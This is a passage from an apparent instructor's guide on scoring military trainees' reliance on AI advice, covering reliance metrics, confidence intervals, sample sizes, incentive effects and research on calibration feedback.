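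The best criterion, the signal detection measure of lean, changes in the same way. With equal costs, it was ln(13/28) / d′. Each of the 13 pieces of wrong advice now counts five times, so it becomes ln(65/28) / d′, which is 0.60 for the Balanced trainee and 0.59 for the Cautious one. Their actual criteria are 0.03 and 0.71. At five to one, the Cautious trainee's lean is therefore about right, but the Balanced trainee should accept advice less often, which would cut the expected cost from 22 to about 19.

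A single ratio for accepting and overriding is a simplification, because the harm often depends on what the advice was. In the convoy exercise, sending vehicles down a blocked road may be five times as bad as making a needless detour. A student who said "passable" and hears "impassable" should then accept the advice if it is more than 1/6 likely to be right, since accepting it risks only a detour. If the answers are the other way round, the threshold is 5/6. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes a medical expert who considers missing a disease the worse error. The expert becomes more willing to accept advice that the disease is present and less willing to accept advice that it is absent. For questions like these, the instructor should attach the costs to the final answers, which are already in the log.

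The officer who would be responsible for the operation should decide how serious each kind of error is. The U.S. Army's doctrinal manual *Risk Management* (2021) gives the commander the authority to accept risk and requires the higher command to tell subordinates who make risk decisions how much risk the commander will accept. In an exercise, the instructor can play the commander and include the weighting in the opening order, for example "treat a wrong acceptance as five times as serious as a wrong override."

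Without that sentence, each trainee has to guess the cost ratio. Their lean roughly indicates the ratio they assumed, because a criterion c is best when the cost ratio is (28/13) × e^(d′ × c). This is about 2.3 for the Balanced trainee and about 6 for the Cautious trainee. If the instructor grades both at five to one, the Balanced trainee loses points for guessing the commander's priorities wrongly, and the score is a poor measure of how well they judged the AI. However, telling trainees the costs is different from rewarding them with points, which can change their behaviour in other ways.

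### How many cases are enough

The Balanced trainee overrode 10 of 13 pieces of wrong advice, for a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 0.77. In another exercise of the same kind, luck alone could easily make it 8 or 12. A confidence interval shows how much this matters, and the Wilson interval works well for small counts. For k successes in n cases, the 95% interval is the centre plus or minus the margin:

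centre = (k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

margin = 1.96 × √[k(n − k)/n + 0.96] / (n + 3.84)

The 95% Wilson interval is 0.50 to 0.92 for the trainee who resisted wrong advice in 10 out of 13 cases, and 0.67 to 0.99 for the Cautious trainee, who resisted it in 12 out of 13. The two ranges overlap so much that 100 cases can't show which trainee is better at resisting wrong advice.

D-prime is no more precise, since the Balanced trainee's 1.41 has an interval of about 0.5 to 2.3 by the usual large-sample approximation. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used Wilson intervals for the hit and false-alarm rates. For d-prime it used a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times (here 1,000) and measures how much the result varies.

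To reduce the margin of error on an RSR of 0.77 to 0.10, an exercise needs about 68 cases (1.96² × 0.77 × 0.23 / 0.10²) in which the trainee's first answer is right and the AI's advice is wrong. Only 13 in every 100 cases meet this condition, so the exercise would need over 500 cases in total. The same margin on the Balanced trainee's relative AI reliance (RAIR) requires about 260 cases in total.

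Few experiments use close to this many cases. Mishra and colleagues gave each person 16 cars to judge, with wrong advice on four. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used 30 problems per person, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calculated RAIR and RSR from 50. Berger and colleagues found that, on average, the person was initially right and the AI wrong in 13% of cases. At that rate, 50 tasks would include six or seven such cases. That can be enough to compare groups, because luck averages out over many people, but it is too few to grade one person.

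An instructor can get more of these cases by making the AI wrong more often. If it were wrong half the time, about 210 cases would provide the 68. But frequent errors may make trainees more willing to override the AI. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a similar effect at airports, where screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare because their response tendency shifts. An exercise with many AI errors may therefore measure discrimination well but misrepresent how readily a trainee would override the real aid.

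Airports have long graded screeners on planted cases. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences rather than chance.

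| Reliability | Suitable for | Planted images needed per screener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions with consequences for the person | 214 |
| 0.9 | The same decisions, ideally | 481 |

The image counts are averages over eight half-year periods. About half of the screeners had seen too few images for a reliability of 0.9 in the first period, and all of them had seen too few in the last.

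Reliability rose with the number of images almost exactly as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability r and the instructor makes it k times as long, the new reliability is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula gives a reliability of only about 0.20 for 13 planted images. Staff and students are only loosely comparable, because reliability also depends on how much people differ from one another, and students on their first course may differ more than certified screeners do. An instructor can check this by splitting a pilot group's cases into two halves and correlating the students' scores on them, then use the formula to work out how many cases the exercise needs.

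Easy cases increase the number of cases needed for a reliable score. As the screeners' average hit rate rose towards 90%, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189, because the screeners' scores differed less. Buser and colleagues advise replacing images that nearly everyone detects. The same advice applies to an AI error that the whole class spots.

Pooling results across exercises helps, and *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommended it for airports. Five exercises like the running example would give a student about 65 chances to override wrong advice. But the pooled score would describe the student's average over the course, so it would understate how well a student who improved was performing by the end.

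Pooling results across a unit is quicker. Twelve students with 13 chances each provide 156 chances, which would reduce the margin of error to about 0.07 if the students were all equally good. But if all twelve saw the same 13 AI errors, the result mainly shows how they handle those errors. Giving students different cases makes the result more general.

A hierarchical estimate combines the two approaches by moving each trainee's score towards the group average, and it moves less reliable scores further. In its simplest form, it is r × the trainee's score + (1 − r) × the group average, where r is the reliability of the score. With a reliability of 0.20 and a group average of 0.70, the Balanced trainee's RSR of 0.77 becomes 0.71 and the Cautious trainee's 0.92 becomes 0.74. These estimates are better guesses than the original scores about how each trainee will do next time, but they make poor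 grades because a strong trainee in a weak class would lose marks for having weak classmates.

Sometimes the instructor shouldn't grade individuals. Suppose the pass mark for RSR is 0.70 and there are 13 chances, so a student needs 10 to pass. A student who overrides 80% of wrong advice in the long run will fail one time in four, and one who overrides only 60% will pass one time in six. Even a score of 13 out of 13 has an interval that extends down to 0.77, so an exercise of this length can't establish that anyone's RSR is above 0.80. When the interval includes the pass mark, it is sensible to withhold the individual grade and discuss the student's decisions with them instead.

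### Trying out the scores before use

Before running the exercise, the instructor can enter the four invented trainees into the scoring spreadsheet and look for any score on which a blanket policy does well. The instructor can also change the AI's accuracy and keep everything else the same. Suppose the AI is right in 60 of the 100 cases, trainees' first answers are still right in 65, and mistakes are still independent. The AI is then right in only 21 of the 47 disagreements.

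The table shows the original results, with the results for the less accurate AI in brackets where they differ. The two losses appear only for the original exercise because they depend on the cues in the case files. The last four rows assume that the trainee with blanket trust adopts every estimate and says "100%" in every case, and that the trainee with blanket distrust ignores every estimate and says "0%". The other two trainees gave no estimates or probabilities.

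| Score | Blanket trust | Blanket distrust | Balanced | Cautious | Blanket-policy test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | 80 (60) | 65 | 83 (75) | 78 (73.5) | Fails |
| Final accuracy minus the better of trainee and AI | 0 (−5) | −15 (0) | +3 (+10) | −2 (+8.5) | Partly passes |
| Accuracy in disagreement cases | 68% (45%) | 32% (55%) | 76% | 63% (73%) | Fails |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 59% (53%) | 83% (75%) | 74% (66%) | Fails |
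| Switch rate | 100% | 0% | 59% (46%) | 37% (27%) | Fails |
| Reliance loss, in points | 7 | 22 | 2 | 7 | Fails alone |
| Discrimination loss, in points | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Fails alone |
| RAIR | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Fails alone |
| RSR | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.92 | Fails alone |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.42 | Passes |
| D-prime | Undefined | Undefined | 1.41 | 1.43 | Passes if software doesn't invent a value |
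| Criterion c | Undefined | Undefined | 0.03 | 0.71 | Shows lean only |
| Automation bias (odds ratio) | Undefined | 0 | 0.28 (0.26) | 0.07 (0.06) | Fails alone |
| Self-anchoring bias (odds ratio) | 0 | Undefined | 0.28 (0.30) | 1.00 | Fails alone |
| Cost at five to one | 65 (130) | 28 (21) | 22 (35) | 19 (20.5) | Fails |
| Weight of advice (WOA) | 1 | 0 | – | – | Fails |
| WOA difference | 0 | 0 | – | – | Passes |
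| Brier score | 0.20 (0.40) | 0.80 (0.60) | – | – | Fails |
| Brier skill score | −0.25 (−0.67) | −4.00 (−1.50) | – | – | Passes |

The Cautious trainee accepts right and wrong advice at the same rates with both AIs, but the trainee's final accuracy is two points below that of accepting all advice with the more accurate AI and 13.5 points above it with the less accurate one.

Cost is even more sensitive. At five to one, the Balanced trainee's total cost rises from 22 to 35, compared with 21 for blanket distrust. The best criterion for this trainee rises from 0.60 to 1.29 because the AI is now wrong in most disagreements. A trainee's tendency to accept or override advice can therefore need to change when the aid is updated, even if it suited the previous version.

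RAIR, RSR and d-prime stay the same only because the calculation holds the acceptance rates fixed. Real trainees might notice the extra errors and accept less of the AI's advice. A worse AI might also make mistakes that are easier to spot, which would raise RSR without any improvement in the trainee. Running a second exercise with a less accurate AI would test this. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied one-off interactions and know less about what happens when an AI's performance changes over time.

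### Which scores to use

To diagnose a trainee, the instructor should report RAIR and RSR as counts with their intervals, such as "accepted 21 of 28 pieces of right advice and overrode 10 of 13 pieces of wrong advice". Counts show clearly how little evidence there is. If the log includes stated probabilities, the instructor can also compare each stated level with how often the AI was right, which gives the trainee something to act on. D-prime and the criterion are worth adding once the instructor has pooled several sessions.

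Reporting only one of the two rates is a common fault. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. In those studies, a participant who rejected all AI advice would get a perfect score.

The best main score for comparing two training methods is RAIR + RSR − 1, averaged over each group and reported with final accuracy and the criterion. Both groups need the same cases and the same AI. In an exercise of 100 cases, chance alone gives each student's combined score a standard deviation of about 0.14, for students like the Balanced trainee. If students' true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, an experiment needs about 48 students per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between the group averages. The instructor should choose the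 main score before seeing any results, because with nearly twenty scores available, one will probably favour the new method by luck.

The cost-weighted total should be the main score only when the purpose is to certify someone to use an aid for a particular task. The test should use the commander's error costs and an AI as accurate as the real one. It should also require a minimum RSR, so that nobody passes by accepting all the advice when the AI happens to do well. The certificate should name the version of the aid, and a new version requires a new test.

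Anyone with a low score should be tested again before losing their job over it. At many European airports, screeners who fall below the minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a separate image test before they resume screening. According to the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2024), an evaluator's record of a task is a starting point, and only commanders assess unit training.

Combining the scores into one number makes it easy to rank a class, but the ranking depends on the weights. The Balanced trainee comes first on final accuracy and on RAIR + RSR − 1, while the Cautious trainee comes first on error cost at a ratio of five to one. Averaging these three scores would only hide the disagreement about how bad each error is.

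A single number can also give the same grade to trainees with opposite faults. A trainee with a RAIR of 0.50 and an RSR of 0.92 gets a combined score of 0.42, and so does one with the two figures reversed, although the first needs to accept more advice and the second needs to question it more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar contrast among teams answering questions with AI help. Skill at the questions didn't predict skill at using the AI, and middling teams best balanced under-reliance and over-reliance. One strong team relied on the AI too little, while one weak team relied on it too much. A composite of task skill and reliance would have made that difference harder to see.

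Army trainers already record such results separately. Their evaluation outlines list the steps of a task, and evaluators mark each step GO or NO GO, paying special attention to critical steps and those that leaders perform. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025) explains that marking each step shows which step or sub-step needs more training. RAIR and RSR could each have a line on such an outline, but the counts should be written in, because a report for the Army's research institute, ARI, warns that GO/NO GO marks may not distinguish well enough between performances. With a pass mark of 10 out of 13, for example, a trainee who caught 10 errors would get the same GO as one who caught all 13.

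## What rewards and feedback do to trainees' reliance

When a score counts towards a grade, students have a reason to raise it the easiest way they can, which may not be to judge the AI's advice better. Researchers have tested this with small bonuses and with the chance of another job. In both cases, people changed how often they accepted AI advice, but there is little evidence that they got better at choosing when to accept it.

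### Bonuses for working without the AI

Checking a map and an engineer's report takes effort, while accepting the AI's answer takes almost none. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects a rational person. Suppose a right answer earns γ points, a wrong one loses β points, and the effort of working through the case feels like losing λ points. The AI is right with probability P(AI), and the student would be right with probability P(H) after doing the work.

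1. Accepting the advice is worth P(AI) × γ − (1 − P(AI)) × β.
2. Doing the work is worth P(H) × γ − (1 − P(H)) × β − λ.
3. Accepting is at least as good when P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β).

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and the effort of reading the file counts as a loss of 0.2, the last term is 0.1. A student who would be right 80% of the time after reading the file should then accept any advice that is at least 70% likely to be right. The gap between these two percentages shrinks as the stakes rise, and is one percentage point when a right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses ten.

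Many experiments on AI advice did not pay participants extra for being right. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies that used online crowd workers. Of the 88 that described their payments, 41 mentioned only a fixed payment. Acceptance rates from such studies may be a poor guide to how often officers protecting a convoy would accept AI advice.

One remedy is to pay a bonus, θ, for right answers that people reach on their own. The condition for accepting becomes:

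P(AI) ≥ P(H) + (θ × P(H) − λ) / (γ + β)

The bonus exactly offsets the effort when θ = λ / P(H), which is 0.25 points in the example. A bonus of 0.5 points is too large, because the student would then accept the AI's advice only if it were at least 90% likely to be right. They would reject advice that is 85% likely to be right in favour of their own answer, which is 80% likely to be right.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the picture themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. The flat-bonus group earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the picture themselves. The targeted-bonus group earned 3p, plus 6p if they had solved the picture themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

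| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Final accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed (of 30) | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus doubled the pay for a right answer. Leaving effort aside, accepting was then worthwhile only if the AI was at least twice as likely to be right as the participant. But participants could choose to solve a picture and then enter the AI's answer from memory, and some admitted they chose to solve pictures just to collect the bonus.

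Some matches were honest, because people who solve a picture themselves will often reach the same answer as the AI. If the rates in the second row are shares of all pictures, matches rose from about 35% of solved pictures to 52%. That suggests copying increased, but by less than the raw rates imply.

Recorded acceptance also became a worse measure of reliance. On pictures where the AI did better than people, the flat bonus cut acceptance from 73.4% to 29.7%, yet accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.1%. Participants were probably still using many of the AI's answers without officially accepting them.

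The targeted bonus looks better, mainly because accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% on pictures where people did better than the AI. But the overall accuracy differences between the groups are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which chance could easily produce with 60 people per group. The paper reports them as highly significant, probably because its weighting made the sample look larger than it was. The fall in acceptance is far too large to be due to chance. The targeted bonus also increased people's mental workload.

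For a staff course, rewarding correct final answers is safer than rewarding overrides of the AI. A visible bonus on selected cases would also show students which advice to doubt, which they are supposed to work out themselves. The two-step protocol avoids part of the effort problem because students work through each case before the advice appears, but they may still put less work into a first answer if they know help is coming.

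### When evaluators can see who follows the AI

Students may also change their behaviour because of what the instructor can see. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to categorise 50 blurred pictures each. Workers gave an answer, then saw the AI's and chose between the two if they differed. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that an HR specialist would rate them, and that the firm would use the ratings to decide whom to rehire at double the pay.

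The specialist saw only final accuracy for one group of workers, but for the others also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Making this visible reduced switching from 30.5% to 26.2% of pictures, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

The workers' accuracy did not improve when they switched answers or when they kept their own, so they had not become more selective. They spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Either group could have scored 85% by accepting all of the AI's advice.

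This happened even though workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform didn't help. Their worry had some basis. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate other workers, and paid each rater according to the accuracy of the person they were matched with. The raters treated three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer. In the running example, the Balanced trainee accepts nine more pieces of advice than the Cautious trainee and gets five more answers right. At that rate, the extra acceptances would cancel out the credit for a little over three of those five answers.

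Almog's model explains why accuracy falls. If only accuracy counts, workers should switch whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own answer. If they expect each switch to hurt their rating as much as losing 10 percentage points of accuracy on that picture, they will switch only when they are less than 75% sure, so they will keep some answers that are less likely to be right than the AI's. An expected reward for switching also lowers accuracy, because it makes people accept advice that is worse than their own answer. That could happen in a headquarters that wants to show its staff use AI.

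An instructor's display should therefore replace the raw acceptance rate with separate counts of right advice accepted and wrong advice overridden. Almog did not test such a display, and it might not remove the worry completely, since anyone can add up the acceptances.

### False first answers

A student can raise their relative AI reliance (RAIR) by giving a first answer they know to be wrong. Suppose the student is sure the route is impassable but enters "passable". If the AI's advice is "impassable", the student switches, and the log records that they accepted correct advice.

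Suppose the Cautious trainee first gives a false answer in 25 cases where they are sure of the true answer and are right. An AI that is right 80% of the time will disagree with the false answer in 20 of these cases and agree with it in five. The trainee then gives the true answer as their final one in all 25.

| | Honest first answers | 25 false first answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAIR | 14/28 = 0.50 | 34/48 = 0.71 |
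| RSR | 12/13 = 0.92 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Final accuracy | 78 | 78 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 65 | 40 |

The trainee's judgment has not improved, but their combined score is now higher than the Balanced trainee's 0.52. A score for improvement over the first answer would be even easier to inflate, rising from 13 points to 38.

The simplest remedy is to score first answers too, and to tell students so. The trainee above would lose 25 points on the first-answer score. Scoring first answers also gives honest students a reason to work on the case before the advice arrives. Another warning sign in the log is the five cases where the trainee dropped a wrong answer that matched the AI's.

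As a further safeguard, the software in Almog's experiment went straight to the next picture when a worker's first answer matched the AI's. With that rule, the five false answers that matched the AI's would stand, and the trainee's final accuracy would fall to 73. But the instructor could no longer see whether students reconsider an answer after the AI has agreed with it.

Nobody in these experiments was caught giving false first answers. But Holstein and colleagues' participants were willing to game the rules for 3p a picture, and trainees would have a stronger incentive to do so if their course grade depended on the score.

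### Prizes for the top score

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is the best strategy only for students who want the highest expected score. Some students may care more about beating their classmates. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who want to do better than a rival and found that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe.

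*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that fits the convoy exercise. Suppose a student thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right and knows that a rival will say 90%. If the student says 80%, they beat the rival only when the AI is wrong, which they think has a 20% chance. If they say 95%, they win whenever the AI is right, and their expected Brier score worsens by only about 0.02.

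This also happens in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games built one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit. He then chose the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make the honest report strictly better than every other report. The contest has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do just as well as the honest one.

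Their solution is a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. With two students and one case, each student's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between their own score and the other student's, where a score is 1 minus the squared error. In the example, the student expects a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly saying 80% and a 49.4% chance by saying 95%. Honesty again gives the student the better chance, but the odds are close to even. With many separate cases, the contest can run one lottery per case and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes more likely to win as the number of cases grows.

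Few instructors would want to award a course prize by lottery. An easier option is to give no prize for the best probability estimates and compare each student with a fixed standard, as the Brier skill score does.

### When wrong advice costs little

Students have little reason to notice how accurate an aid is if following its wrong advice carries almost no penalty. An experiment from the US Naval Research Laboratory shows how this can happen, although it tested an ordinary alarm rather than AI advice. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014) had 60 students operate a simulated mining drill. Students earned three minerals a second while they kept the mouse on a moving target. An alarm signaled when to check a cart in another window, and a full cart earned them 100 minerals if they responded correctly.

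Each of four groups had a different alarm. The alarms were about equally good at telling full carts from other carts, with a d-prime of about 2.3, but they sounded at very different rates. The alarm that sounded most often caught 91% of full carts and gave a false alarm for 15% of the others. The one that sounded least often caught 67% and gave a false alarm for 3%.

Students answered about 97% of alarms no matter which alarm system they had, so those whose system went off most often checked the cart most often. They did not ignore more alarms when more were false, or check more on their own when the system missed more full carts.

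This behaviour was sensible given the rewards. If a check took five seconds, the trainee lost 15 minerals of drilling, so it was worth answering any alarm with more than a 15% chance of being right. Zuniga and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the simple rewards and the lack of a real penalty for trusting the alarm. In the convoy exercise, an instructor who wants students to look for the AI's errors needs to penalise them for running into a blocked road.

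### Feedback on judgment and information about the task

An instructor can tell students whether each answer was right, show them a summary of how well they judge, or teach them more about the task. The summaries and the lessons seem to improve different skills. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, showed 84 psychology students slides of artworks and asked how likely each was to come from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides before training and 100 after.

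One group received performance feedback, which was a graph comparing their stated probabilities with how often they were right, and a few minutes of personal advice. Another attended a 30-minute lecture on how to recognise each period, and a third received no training. Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers, and discrimination is the resolution part of the Brier score.

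| Change from before to after | Performance feedback | Lecture | No training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 to 10.6 | 17.6 to 18.4 | 18.8 to 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 to −2.2 | 4.1 to 11.2 | 4.9 to 2.3 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 to 0.039 | 0.054 to 0.092 | 0.055 to 0.056 |
| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 to 0.116 | 0.109 to 0.141 | 0.112 to 0.135 |

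Performance feedback reduced students' overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination. Students who heard the lecture improved their discrimination but remained overconfident, and their overconfidence increased on the easy slides. They had learned something useful about art but overestimated how much. The results are clearest for the hard slides, because students without training also improved their discrimination on the easy ones.

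The experiment involved no AI advice, but it supports giving performance feedback to the Exaggerating trainee and teaching the signs of an AI error to a trainee who says "80%" for every case. Stone and Opel advise combining the two. Otherwise, a student who has just learned that the aid often gets route timings wrong may become too confident of spotting every error.

Showing students their discrimination score probably won't improve it, because a student who learns that their d-prime is 0.4 still doesn't know what they should have noticed in the file. Stone and Opel describe an earlier experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast football results. Feedback on calibration made them better calibrated, but feedback on discrimination improved neither calibration nor discrimination.

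### How quickly people learn, and what carries over

Performance feedback can work quickly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with three sessions. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

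The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. These experiments also included no AI advice, so a staff course should not assume that practice on general-knowledge questions will teach students to judge an AI planner. Practising on the aid's own answers would be better.

The evidence closest to a military setting comes from Canada's defence research agency. Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course, again without AI advice. Analysts answered true-or-false questions about city populations and gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

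Before the course, the analysts' ranges were too narrow, a form of overconfidence, and the course made them better calibrated. The analysts were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made that worse. Those who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, not better at knowing when to be confident. The study had no untrained comparison group, but a general loss of confidence explains both results well.

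A course that repeatedly warns students about AI errors could have the same effect. Students who trust the aid too much would benefit, but those who already reject good advice would reject more of it. The instructor should therefore check whether each student trusts the aid too much or too little before telling the whole class to be more sceptical.

### Feedback with AI advice

Two studies that tested feedback with AI advice are harder to interpret. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers. Participants answered six questions in two steps, then four others, then six more the same way as the first six. For some participants, the middle four were a tutorial that showed the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

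He and colleagues hoped that a more realistic view of their own ability would help people rely on the AI appropriately. After each set, participants guessed how many answers they had got right. Among those who took the tutorial, people who guessed too high after the first set had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements in that set, compared with 53% for those who guessed accurately.

| | Guessed too high: before | After | Guessed too low: before | After |
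| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAIR | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Final accuracy | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |

The tutorial seems to have helped people who overestimated themselves and harmed people who underestimated themselves. Only the declines were significant by the study's own standard. He et al. suggest that the second group finished the tutorial with an illusion of being better than the AI.

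Luck is another possible explanation. Someone who does unusually well on six questions is likely to have underestimated their score, and will probably do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. The opposite is true of someone who does unusually badly. Each person's relative self-reliance (RSR) is also based on at most two cases, because the AI was wrong only twice per set. When He and colleagues compared the second sets of all participants who had the tutorial with those of all who didn't, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

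The evidence that this tutorial harmed or helped anyone is therefore weak. An instructor introducing a similar tutorial could give it to half the class first, then compare students in the two halves who made the same kind of misjudgment.

Feedback may also fail to change how reliable people say the AI is. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. In each case, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then stated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases they gave the same number as before, and in 76.4% they changed it by less than five percentage points.

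Some of this stability is reasonable. In one of the study's benchmarks, a person's starting belief counts as much as ten observed cases. If that belief is 80%, one more right answer should raise it only to about 82%, while an error should lower it to about 73%. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten would report no change after a right answer.

On average, reports moved about half as far as the benchmark recommended. Those that did change moved 95% as far as recommended on average, although leaving out the unchanged reports was bound to raise this figure. Biswas and colleagues warn that a person whose report didn't change may still have learned something, because small changes of mind may not appear in the reports.

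But people who never changed their number still ended up worse informed than those who changed it at least once. Both groups' stated beliefs were off by about 30 percentage points at the start of a task. By the end, the error had fallen to about 21 points for people who changed their number and was still about 30 for those who didn't.

A staff course that offers only five probability options would hide even more of these small changes, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a student has ignored the feedback. A running total, such as "the AI was right in 14 of your last 20 disagreements", might be easier to learn from than a single result. Biswas and colleagues recommend testing such summaries, but their study did not include one.
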